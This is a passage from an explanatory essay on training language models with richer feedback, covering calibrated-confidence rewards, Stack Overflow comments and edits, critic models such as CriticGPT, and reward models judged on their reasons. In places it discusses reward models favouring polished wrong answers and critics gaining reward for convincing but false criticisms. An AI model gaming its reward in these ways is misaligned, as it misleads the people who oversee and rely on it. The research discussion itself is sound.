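The reward model scores the answer with the confidence statement removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 and states a confidence of 0.9 gets a final score of 3.8. An answer that scores 1 gets a final score of 0.2 if it states 0.9, but 1.8 if it states 0.1.

Neither repair requires anyone to know the correct answer, so developers can use both on open-ended questions. But a "good" answer still means one that raters or the reward model liked. If the reward model scores a polished wrong answer highly, the adjustment adds a bonus for being confident about it.

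Replacing the reward model with an answer key removes that problem but creates another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

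"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected score is:

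p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, it works out as follows:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.00 | "I don't know" |

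(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a cost of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school exams have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold, because developers would otherwise have to guess how cautious a model should be. They also want the penalties added to tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. A separate test for invented facts would have little influence if all the prominent tests still rewarded guessing.

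Forum voting has a rough version of this penalty, since downvotes can push an answer's score below zero and users who stay silent lose nothing. But besides answering outright or staying silent, a user who is 60 per cent sure can post the answer and say how sure they are.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do the same. It gives an answer together with a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1, and receives this reward:

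reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right. A stated confidence of 0.6 scores 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it's wrong, an average of 0.36. A stated confidence of 1.0 scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it's wrong, an average of only 0.20.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and that maximum rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its probability of being right. Without the separate point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

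Kalai and colleagues' penalty makes abstaining the better choice below the threshold, but this reward still favours answering. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right, labelled 0.2, earns 0.04 on average. The user sees the guess with its label and can decide whether to try it.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained another copy on mathematics. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

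| Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other tests, after training on two-paragraph questions | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the subjects the models had trained on, while calibration improved a great deal. Right-or-wrong training had made calibration worse on the six other tests, where the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. Better instructions couldn't replace the new reward. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on the two-paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

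An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.62 and be perfectly calibrated. On the two-paragraph questions, the trained model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

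This weakness matters because a misplaced hedge can do harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on how people treat hedged messages from an AI. When the researchers used their knowledge of the truth to hedge only wrong messages, acceptance of those messages fell from 59 to 34 per cent. Acceptance of correct messages fell from 79 to 74 per cent, which wasn't a significant change.

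When the AI chose where to hedge, 69 per cent of the messages it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of these wrong messages fell from 57 to 41 per cent, but acceptance of the correct messages it hedged fell further, from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of wrong messages it did not hedge rose from 56 to 62 per cent. The paper reports no significant differences for these self-chosen hedges, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that people take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

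Even a well-calibrated confidence figure omits the conditions under which an answer works. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who ask how to replace a word in a file use Linux and the rest use macOS. With no other information about them, a perfectly calibrated assistant would answer `sed -i` with a confidence of 0.7. This is right on average, but it gives Linux users needless doubt and Mac users a command that will fail. The calibration reward gives no credit for mentioning macOS, because it compares one answer with one answer key.

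Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their theory. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, nobody can identify the error from the question and answer alone.

To reward an answer for stating the conditions under which it works, a grader would have to try it in several settings and check whether the writer correctly said where it would fail. A program could do this for `sed -i` by running it on both systems, but like any automatic test, it would cover only the conditions somebody had thought of.

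## Comments that point out errors

Readers keep trying public answers in conditions nobody had thought of, and when the code fails on their machine, some comment to say so. Zhang and colleagues, who documented the `overflow:hidden` thread, studied the 32.3 million comments posted under Stack Overflow answers by August 2017. Half of the site's answers had at least one comment. Users wrote more comments than answers every year from 2009 on, and about three comments for every two answers from 2013.

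The median comment was only 115 characters long, but 23 per cent of the answers with comments were shorter than their comments combined.

### What commenters write

Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 3,000 comments sentence by sentence, so one comment could belong to several types.

| Type | Share of comments | What the commenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 37.7% | Adds a clarification, another solution, an example or a link |
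| Inquiry | 19.7% | Asks a question or requests information |
| Praise | 17.4% | Thanks or compliments the answerer |
| Weakness | 17.3% | Names a flaw, an error or outdated advice, or disagrees |
| Irrelevant | 14.7% | Writes about something else |
| Improvement | 5.9% | Supplies a correction or extends the answer to other cases |
| Advantage | 4.5% | Explains why or where the answer works well |

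The researchers classed 75.6 per cent of the comments as informative, setting aside praise and irrelevant remarks. If the sample is representative, users had written more than five million comments that pointed out a weakness.

The largest group of these, 7.9 per cent of all comments, pointed out a flaw or limitation. Another 4.6 per cent reported an error in the code, 3.7 per cent disagreed with the answer and 1.0 per cent said it was out of date. In one case, an answerer had posted code that turns a JavaScript object (a bundle of named values) into the text at the end of a web address. A commenter added a condition that the answerer had left out, warning that the code handled only plain objects and that nested objects needed a different approach.

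Only 5.1 per cent of the comments supplied a correction, less than a third of the share that named a weakness. It is easier to see that code fails than to know how to fix it, and people can report a failure in a comment without having a better answer. The labels don't measure how often the commenters were right, because a mistaken objection counts as a weakness just as a sound one does.

### Early thanks and late objections

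Almost 78 per cent of the comments appeared within a day of the answer, but later comments were more often informative. The informative share was 70.8 per cent on the first day, 78.4 per cent after three days and 81.0 per cent after a year. Comments about weaknesses also tended to arrive later than most other informative comments. In April 2017, for instance, a user reported that an accepted answer from January 2016 no longer worked and explained which part of the code to change.

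On accepted answers, 77.1 per cent of the comments came after the asker had accepted, so acceptance didn't end the discussion. The figure includes thanks and follow-up questions, so it doesn't measure how often readers disputed the asker's choice.

Askers wrote 45.2 per cent of all comments, answerers 31.1 per cent, and everyone else about 24 per cent. Askers mostly praised, asked questions and pointed out weaknesses, while answerers mostly defended or extended what they had written. After the first month, people who had posted neither the question nor an answer wrote the majority of comments, so the long-term checking of answers depends largely on them.

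Users who point out errors are often not experts by the site's measure, reputation. Those who named a weakness had a median of 465 points when they commented, compared with about 1,340 for those who offered an improvement. Newcomers may run into more problems or be readier to report them. Experienced users with at least 2,000 points could also edit the answer instead of commenting.

### Rules that discouraged corrections

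A user with 465 points who knew how to fix an answer faced the contradictory instructions described earlier. The guidance on comments was to suggest an edit, but reviewers could send the user back to the comments. Posting a new answer was a poor alternative because it would mostly repeat the old one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under these rules, such users were effectively told to stay silent.

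That claim is slightly too strong. The guidance also invited constructive criticism, so a user could always write "this fails on nested objects". It discouraged comments that also supplied the fix. The only evidence that reviewers sent people back to the comments is one rejected edit.

The rules restricted newcomers much more. In September 2017, only 11.7 per cent of users had the 50 points needed to comment on other people's threads. The rest could suggest an edit or post an answer, but they had no proper place to write "this didn't work for me". Many of those accounts were probably inactive, but the restriction applied to the kind of outsider whose late comments were most often informative.

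When Stack Overflow opened commenting to everyone in October 2025, it said that the thresholds had once been a defence against spam but now kept new members from contributing. In its older guidance, the company described comments as temporary notes, but it now argues that long-standing comments add historical value after the original problem has been solved.

At the time of the 2019 study, commenters earned no reputation but could earn two badges, one for posting ten comments and one for posting ten that each scored at least 5. The site had awarded the easier badge 881,649 times and the harder one 10,232 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving points for useful comments but recognise that this could attract users who post worthless comments for the points.

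### Which comments readers see

Jeff Atwood, Stack Overflow's co-founder, deliberately limited comments on the site. In Coding Horror's *Web Discussions*, he argues that a question-and-answer site built like a discussion forum will get worse at providing answers. Stack Overflow allowed one level of replies and showed only the top few comments by default.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers?*, examined how well the site's comment display worked. Stack Overflow at first hid all comments, but this buried too much information, so from 2009 it showed the five highest-scoring comments under each answer. When scores were tied, the older comment came first. Readers had to click a link to see the rest, which Google didn't index.

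Votes were supposed to bring the most useful comments to the top, but 87 per cent of comments had a score of zero. Suppose an answer has seven comments, one with three votes and six with none. The page shows the comment with votes and the four oldest of the others, and hides the two newest, whatever they contain. For 97.3 per cent of the answers with hidden comments, the site hid at least one comment while showing another with the same score.

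The rule therefore favoured early comments, although later ones were more often informative. Hidden comments also tended to stay hidden, because readers seldom vote for comments they haven't seen. By September 2017 the site was hiding 4.4 million comments under 1.3 million answers. These answers were among its most popular, with an average score of 11.1, compared with 3.0 for answers whose comments were all visible. The researchers read samples of hidden and visible comments and found more than 70 per cent of each group informative.

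Users could not downvote comments, so a false objection and a correct one that nobody had noticed could both have a score of zero. Readers had to judge such objections for themselves, but in a small survey for the 2019 study, 10 of 22 participants read comments only occasionally or not at all.

In the 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing very short visible comments with the longest hidden ones that have the same score, because longer comments are more likely to be informative. Since October 2025 the site has let every user vote on comments, which may also leave fewer comments with tied scores. The figures on hidden comments all predate that change.

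### What a preference pair leaves out

Even an overlooked comment contains information that a preference pair lacks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example. A user asked for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. But `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` also starts that way, so the function would open a file outside the folder.

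A forum user could quote the faulty path check, explain how someone could bypass it, and name a safer function. A preference label would record only that a rater chose another answer, which is at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. To learn that this kind of path check is dangerous, the reward model would need many other pairs in which answers containing it lost and length, tone and formatting didn't explain the result equally well.

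Some developers have therefore trained critic models, which write criticisms of another model's answers. Like a forum comment, a criticism gives a reason that others can check.

### Early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI worked on summaries rather than code. They asked for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one case, the story was about a quiet king, and the model gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game, since the king turned out to be a Minecraft character.

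The researchers trained a model to imitate criticisms written by people. They then asked human reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight of the model's criticisms. Reviewers with this help found about 50 per cent more faults. They found something to criticise in 78 per cent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 per cent for reviewers without help, and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6.

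Reviewers who see a long list of complaints might accept bad ones. In a test of this, people wrote summaries that each had a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with a model's help. The writers judged 73 per cent of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71 per cent of the assisted ones, so the extra faults were mostly real. Many were minor, though, and most of the model's criticisms were about omissions.

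The same model also learned to classify answers as flawed or not, without naming the flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared this skill with writing criticisms and found signs that models could detect bad answers without explaining what was wrong with them. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly narrow. Forums have a similar problem, because readers can vote an answer down without leaving a comment.

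### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved on to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Given a question and an answer, it quoted parts of the answer and commented on them. The researchers trained it much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, except that the raters judged criticisms rather than answers.

Raters can't easily judge a criticism if they don't know whether the code has a bug. For OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had just found it. The same contractor then compared several criticisms of the altered code, and could easily tell which had caught the bug. The contractors also had access to a critic model, and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because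 raters agreed less about which criticisms were good.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. The raters preferred the model's criticisms to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself.

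The 63 per cent figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but it is also biased. The researchers took these natural bugs from answers in which a human rater had already noticed a clear problem, so the bugs were probably easier than average for people to spot. The human reviewers also weren't the best available. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. Forums have an advantage in library knowledge, since the people who comment on an answer about a library often use it.

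CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia far more often than people did. The more claims a critic makes, the more likely it is to find the real bug and the more likely it is to report a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate criticisms for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

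In an invented example, one criticism scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and quotes four. If each quoted passage adds a bonus of 0.1, the short criticism wins by 2.2 to 1.8, but if the bonus is 0.5, the long one wins by 3.4 to 3.0. A developer can therefore adjust how many complaints reviewers get without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

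Human reviewers could also work from CriticGPT's draft, and they often deleted some of its comments. Reviewers who did this wrote far more comprehensive criticisms than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself. They didn't catch more than the model, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. Whenever it reported a problem, a second contractor read the criticism and reviewed the answer. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, only 6 per cent got a similarly low rating.

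The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers for the first group, and reading a criticism may make a reviewer harsher. Even so, hundreds of answers with serious faults had entered the training data marked as perfect. In the other 76 per cent of reviews, the reviewers found no serious problem, so someone using the critic this way would spend most of their time on false alarms and small faults.

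McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but they didn't train one to test this. Their code samples were also short. CriticGPT couldn't examine a project with several files, where a bug may depend on lines far apart.

### Learning from the reasons people give

A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a criticism of both and then picks the better one. Developers usually reward it when its choice matches a human label, even if its reasons for the choice are bad. A random guess would match the label half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

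In one of the paper's examples, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first because it is better organised. The human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. If training used only the reviewer's choice, the model would receive full reward despite missing those errors.

To measure how common this is, Wang and colleagues compared the models' criticisms with criticisms that people had written of the same answers. When the models chose the right answer, their criticism was still flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small specialised model. A language model judged a criticism flawed if it overlapped too little with the human one, so a sound objection that the person hadn't thought of could count as flawed.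 These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers then used the overlap as part of the reward. A language model extracts the main points from both criticisms, leaving out trivial complaints, and calculates F1, which here combines the share of the model's points that match the person's with the share of the person's points that the model found. Suppose the person made two points and the model made three. If two of them match, F1 is 0.8, and if only one matches, it is 0.4. The reward is:

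- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and F1 is above 0.5

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reasons count. A reply in the wrong format gets −1. Counting only how many of the person's points the model found would be risky, because a model could raise that score by listing as many complaints as possible.

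Two language models were much better at judging whether the reasons were sound when they had a human criticism to compare them with, though the sample was tiny. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 49 examples that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini judged the reasons correctly in 49 per cent of cases alone, and in 86 per cent when it compared them with the main points of a human criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73 to 92 per cent.

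Few collections of preference pairs include such reasons because they are expensive to write, so the researchers trained another model to predict the overlap score where no human criticism existed. They had to keep updating this model during training because its accuracy fell as the reward model's criticisms changed. Giving the bonus only where human criticism existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

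A reward model with 7 billion parameters trained this way picked the preferred answer 63.4 per cent of the time, averaged over seven tests, compared with 61.6 per cent for the same model trained without the bonus. (The paper prints an average of 64.8 for the new method, but its seven scores average 63.4.) The gain in picking answers was small, and the written criticisms improved more. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a small model's programs using only the criticisms, 87.2 per cent of the revised programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3 per cent when the criticisms came from the model trained without the bonus.

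The new model also used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the other used "comprehensive" and "clear" more. The researchers trained an assistant with each reward model. Four AI judges preferred the new method's assistant in 52 per cent of comparisons and the other in 39 per cent, with the rest tied. The new method's assistant also gave shorter answers. The CriticGPT study lacked such a test, although the judges here were language models rather than people.

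### How a critic differs from a commenter

People who comment on a forum answer have often run the code. CriticGPT could only read the question and answer, yet it caught more inserted bugs than reviewers who could run the code. But it couldn't test whether the bugs it suspected were real. A critic that could run the program, as coding agents already can, could drop many of its invented bugs before anyone saw them.

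Commenters earn no reputation for their comments, but many have a stake in the answer. Three quarters of comments come from the asker, who wants a working solution, or the answerer, who may want to defend the answer. The outsiders who arrive after a month come closest to disinterested reviewers. A critic model has no answer of its own to defend, but its training rewards criticisms that raters like. A convincing false criticism may score well if it is too obscure for raters to check, which is why the inserted bugs were so useful. Training does penalise false objections that raters notice, whereas forum readers can't vote a comment down.

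More seriously, a critic may miss the same mistakes as the author. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. They regarded this as an advantage because the critic should be able to recognise any mistake that the author can. By the same reasoning, the critic may miss mistakes that the author doesn't recognise. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the study also started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

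The bugs in the CriticGPT study can't show how serious this is. People wrote the inserted bugs, so these weren't the model's own mistakes, and people had already caught the natural ones. The test on "flawless" answers shows that a critic can find errors a person missed, but an error that both missed would still be in the data. Using a critic from another company might help, if different models' errors aren't too similar.

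The timing of these comments is harder to copy in assistant training. CriticGPT reviewed answers while developers were collecting training data, but the user who reported in April 2017 that an answer no longer worked may have been describing a failure that didn't exist when the answer was written. To catch such errors, a developer would have to keep old answers and recheck them using a critic with access to the current versions of the software.

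## Edits that repair answers

After a comment points out a mistake, somebody still has to change the answer. Users without enough reputation to edit it directly can only suggest a change, which several senior users then review (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Better Answers*). *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) reports that reviewers often reject edits that depart from what the author meant or make only cosmetic changes.

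Stack Overflow keeps every version of a post and records who changed which part and when. This makes it fairly safe to let strangers edit, because the author can easily undo a bad change.

Most edits are small. *SOTorrent* (Baltes, Dumani and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed Stack Overflow's edit history and found that users had edited 36.1 per cent of posts at least once. Of these edits, 44.1 per cent changed only one line. Repairs can be quick while the author and the asker are both present. In one thread, the author edited an answer three times within 35 minutes while the asker posted three comments on it.

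### How often criticism leads to a repair

In their study of comments, Zhang and colleagues found that 61.9 per cent of the 11.4 million answers with comments had never changed, and only 14.1 per cent had changed after a comment. They call the 14.1 per cent an upper bound, because an edit may have nothing to do with the comments before it. But they seem to have compared each answer's last edit with its latest comment. If so, they missed any repair that was followed by another comment, such as "thanks", and the true figure could be higher.

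The 14.1 per cent also covers comments of every kind, and only about one in six points out a weakness, so many of the unedited answers may have needed no repair. Comments that request a change are more useful to examine.

Soni and Nadi (2019) concluded in *Analyzing Comment-Induced Updates on Stack Overflow* that many answers stay the same even after comments that call for an update. According to Mai and colleagues' account of the study, 4.6 per cent of all comments led to an update, and authors and editors ignored 27.5 per cent of the requests for one. The second figure is uncertain because Soni and Nadi used simple rules to classify the comments, and Nadi later wrote with another colleague that most of the errors came from deciding whether a comment had called for an update.

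Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, examined 1,221 comments. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) summarises their results: 51.7 per cent of the comments requested an update, 55.3 per cent of these requests got a response within 24 hours, and 36.5 per cent still had none after a year. Only about 8 per cent got their first response after the first day but within the year, so a request that had no response after a day had less than a one in five chance of getting one by the end of the year. Some responses were only clarifying comments, which left the answer unchanged.

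### Answers that go out of date

Later requests often concern software that has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads in which the question or an answer used the same word, which left 52,177 answer threads.

In 58.4 per cent of these threads, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so those answers were probably out of date when posted. One answerer recommended SoapFormatter, a tool for saving data in Microsoft's .NET system. Three minutes later, a commenter wrote that it was obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter instead. That correction is now out of date too, because Microsoft has since removed BinaryFormatter from .NET as a security risk.

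The 58.4 per cent figure comes from the keyword search, which was wrong about a quarter of the time. For example, it matched a comment describing the result of a call as "obsolete as soon as you got it", which has nothing to do with old software. To measure repairs, the researchers sampled threads until they had confirmed 669 obsolete answers by hand. Users had updated 20.5 per cent of these and added a new answer in 6.3 per cent of cases. They took an average of 118 days to respond. The data end in August 2017, so users may have repaired some of the more recent answers since.

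The researchers also looked for obsolete answers without relying on comments. Numbered documents called RFCs define many internet standards, and a new RFC can replace an old one. Of 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced RFC, users had updated only 611, or 5.7 per cent. An answer can mention an old standard and still give good advice, so not all of these needed repair. But the low rate suggests that few people look for outdated answers when nobody has complained.

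Replacing an old answer can also harm people who use older software. In the hand-checked sample, 63.8 per cent of the obsolete answers still worked for them. One commenter pointed out that an answer was obsolete from version 3.0.0 of Rails, a system for building websites. A careful editor would keep the old code, state that it applies only to earlier versions, and add the new method.

### Why people leave mistakes in place

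In 44.8 per cent of the hand-checked cases, a comment supplied an updated solution. But the person who notices a problem is often not the author. In the larger set of threads, people new to the thread pointed out the problem in 38.2 per cent of cases, compared with 24.3 per cent for the author.

Authors may have lost interest in the subject or have no time. One author, asked to update an obsolete answer, invited the commenter to do it and added, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time."

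The points system gives users little reason to repair wrong answers. An answer's author earns nothing for fixing a mistake and keeps earning points from upvotes if it stays. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the answerer in the `overflow:hidden` thread earned 3,760 points for the flawed answer. Other users who edit an answer directly get no points either, and an accepted suggested edit earns a fifth as many points as one upvote on a competing answer.

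In the hand-checked sample, people updated obsolete answers about three times as often as they wrote new ones to replace them. If points were all that mattered, they would mainly have written new answers, so some people evidently make repairs because they want the page to be right.

Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding repairs with badges or points, but this can encourage bad edits. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* describes earlier research on more than 2.3 million answers. That research found that users made far more edits on days when they earned an editing badge, and that other users were more likely to undo those edits, often because of unwanted formatting or incorrect changes. A reward for repairs would need to depend on whether other users keep an edit or whether it fixes the problem.

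### The edit history as training data

An edit made in response to a comment leaves a record of the old answer, the objection and the new answer. In one example from Shanto and colleagues, an answer from January 2011 analysed Python code with `compiler.parse`. In December 2018, a commenter wrote that the `compiler` module was deprecated in Python 3 and recommended `ast.parse`. Somebody changed the code in September 2022.

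An answer edited in response to a comment makes a better training example than an ordinary preference pair. The two versions are nearly identical, so differences in length or tone can't explain why the new one is better, and the comment identifies both the fault and the fix. Such examples are hard to find because Stack Overflow doesn't record which comment led to which edit.

Tang and Nadi (2021), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes*, matched a comment to an edit only if the comment came first and mentioned code that the edit added or removed, and the commenter and editor were different people. This rule produced 248,399 pairs from answers about Java, JavaScript, Android, PHP and Python. They checked 1,910 of the pairs by hand and confirmed 1,482, or 78 per cent.

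Only 27 per cent of the confirmed pairs were useful for a tool that recommends changes to other people's code. To count as useful, an edit had to change existing code, and its comment had to make sense to someone who hadn't read the question. In a review of the study, Toma (2021) explains that many of the other edits added new blocks of code or responded to comments that depended on context. If the sample is representative, about 52,000 of the 248,399 pairs are both correctly matched and useful.

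The useful pairs could also improve code outside the original thread. Tang and Nadi used them to propose changes to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers accepted 10. In one pair, the edit replaced the text "UTF-8" in a Java command with a built-in constant, and the comment explained that programmers would then no longer have to handle a particular error. Without that explanation, a programmer might see no reason to make the change.

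### Machine-written repairs on the live site

Mai and colleagues used the edit history to train SOUP, a system that repairs Java answers. They counted a pair of comment and edit as valid only if the edit did everything the comment asked for and nothing else, which is a stricter standard than Tang and Nadi's. By this standard, 57.1 per cent of the pairs that Tang and Nadi's rule selected were valid, and the rule missed 87 per cent of the valid pairs in the test.

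Researchers labelled 5,000 pairs by hand and used most of them to train Code Llama, an open model from Meta, to recognise valid ones. The model then selected 78,317 pairs from 304,567 candidates. In a test, 80.8 per cent of its selections were valid, so roughly 15,000 of the 78,317 are probably invalid.

The researchers next trained models to produce the new code from the old code and the comment. Code Llama matched the human edit exactly in 25.6 per cent of cases, up from 0.2 per cent before training. GPT-3.5, without this training, matched it in 2.1 per cent.

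Requiring an exact match is a strict test, because there are often several correct ways to make a repair. But judging whether two repairs are equivalent is also difficult. In one case the human editor wrote `!"small".equals(sizeChoice)` and the model wrote `!sizeChoice.equals("small")`. Mai and colleagues count these as equivalent, but only the model's version crashes if `sizeChoice` is null, meaning it has no value.

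The model did best when the comment described the change to make. Of the 50 exact matches examined, 28 had comments that suggested an improvement and 14 had comments that only named a weakness. Of the 38 valid cases without an exact match, the counts were 5 and 27. A comment such as "this fails on an empty list" leaves the editor to work out what the code should do instead, and the model often couldn't do that.

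The researchers also tested SOUP on the live Stack Overflow site. They selected 50 recent comments that nobody had acted on and submitted the edits SOUP made in response, without telling reviewers that a model had written them. Users accepted 21 of the edits. In one answer, which had 158 votes and had last been edited in 2012, SOUP changed `System.exit(0)`, which reports success, to `System.exit(1)`, because the program was stopping after a failure.

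In a rejected edit, the model copied a made-up value from the comment into the answer, although the commenter meant it only as an example. The acceptance rate of 42 per cent is encouraging for a small model from 2023, but the study has no comparable rate for edits by people. Approval also shows only that reviewers liked an edit, and they may not have run the code. The site's policy prohibited AI-generated content at the time, but the researchers defend the test as small, carefully checked and purely for research.

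In 2026, Shanto and colleagues matched SOUP at recognising valid pairs without training a model for the task. Their system, RAG-Reflect, prompts GPT-4o to decide whether a comment led to an edit, and shows it the three most similar pairs from a labelled collection. The model then checks its decision against rules drawn from the same collection, for instance that a comment containing only thanks doesn't lead to an edit. RAG-Reflect scored 0.78 and SOUP 0.77 on F1, a measure that falls when a system selects invalid pairs or misses valid ones. RAG-Reflect still needs thousands of pairs that people have labelled.

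Shanto and colleagues also point out that all such collections are biased because they contain only problems that somebody fixed, and people never fixed most of the problems raised in comments. A model trained on them may learn the easy repairs that volunteers had time for but get few examples of difficult ones.

### A detector that failed on newer data

Edit histories also keep changing. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of the site's code with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The largest drop was for DICOS, a 2021 tool that looks for insecure code in C, C++ and Android answers. DICOS compares the oldest and newest versions of an answer and treats the old code as insecure if at least two of three things have changed: security-sensitive commands, the order in which the program runs its steps, and security-related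 words in the surrounding discussion.

| Measure | Original study, data from 2020 | Replication, data from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged answers that were insecure | 91% | 11% |
| Recall: insecure answers that the tool flagged | 93% | 87% |
| Accuracy: all answers classified correctly | 89% | 32% |

(Jallow and Bugiel's conference slides give the original recall as 89 per cent, but the counts in their paper support 93.)

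DICOS still caught most of the insecure code, but about nine in ten of its warnings were false. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the drop in precision to the way the site's code had evolved. Some of the drop may also come from changes to the software or from stricter judges. They fixed several bugs in the tool and couldn't reproduce its original results. On the 2020 data it flagged 26,550 answers, while its developers had reported 12,458. The two studies also used different people to judge which warnings were correct.

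An edit doesn't always mean the earlier version was wrong, because people also edit answers to add features, update names or improve the style. An answer that nobody has corrected may also be wrong. Jallow and Bugiel describe a piece of C code from January 2013 with three security weaknesses that nobody had fixed by December 2018. By July 2020, an editor had fixed two of them. A data set from 2018 would contain the faulty code with no sign of the problem.

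### Separate models for feedback and editing

Developers can also pay people to criticise and revise answers, and then train models to do both jobs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia in *HelpSteer3*, with more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five people wrote a few sentences of feedback on each model-written reply. Other annotators then edited the reply using the three judgements that agreed best. They skipped replies that most people considered perfect and those that needed a complete rewrite.

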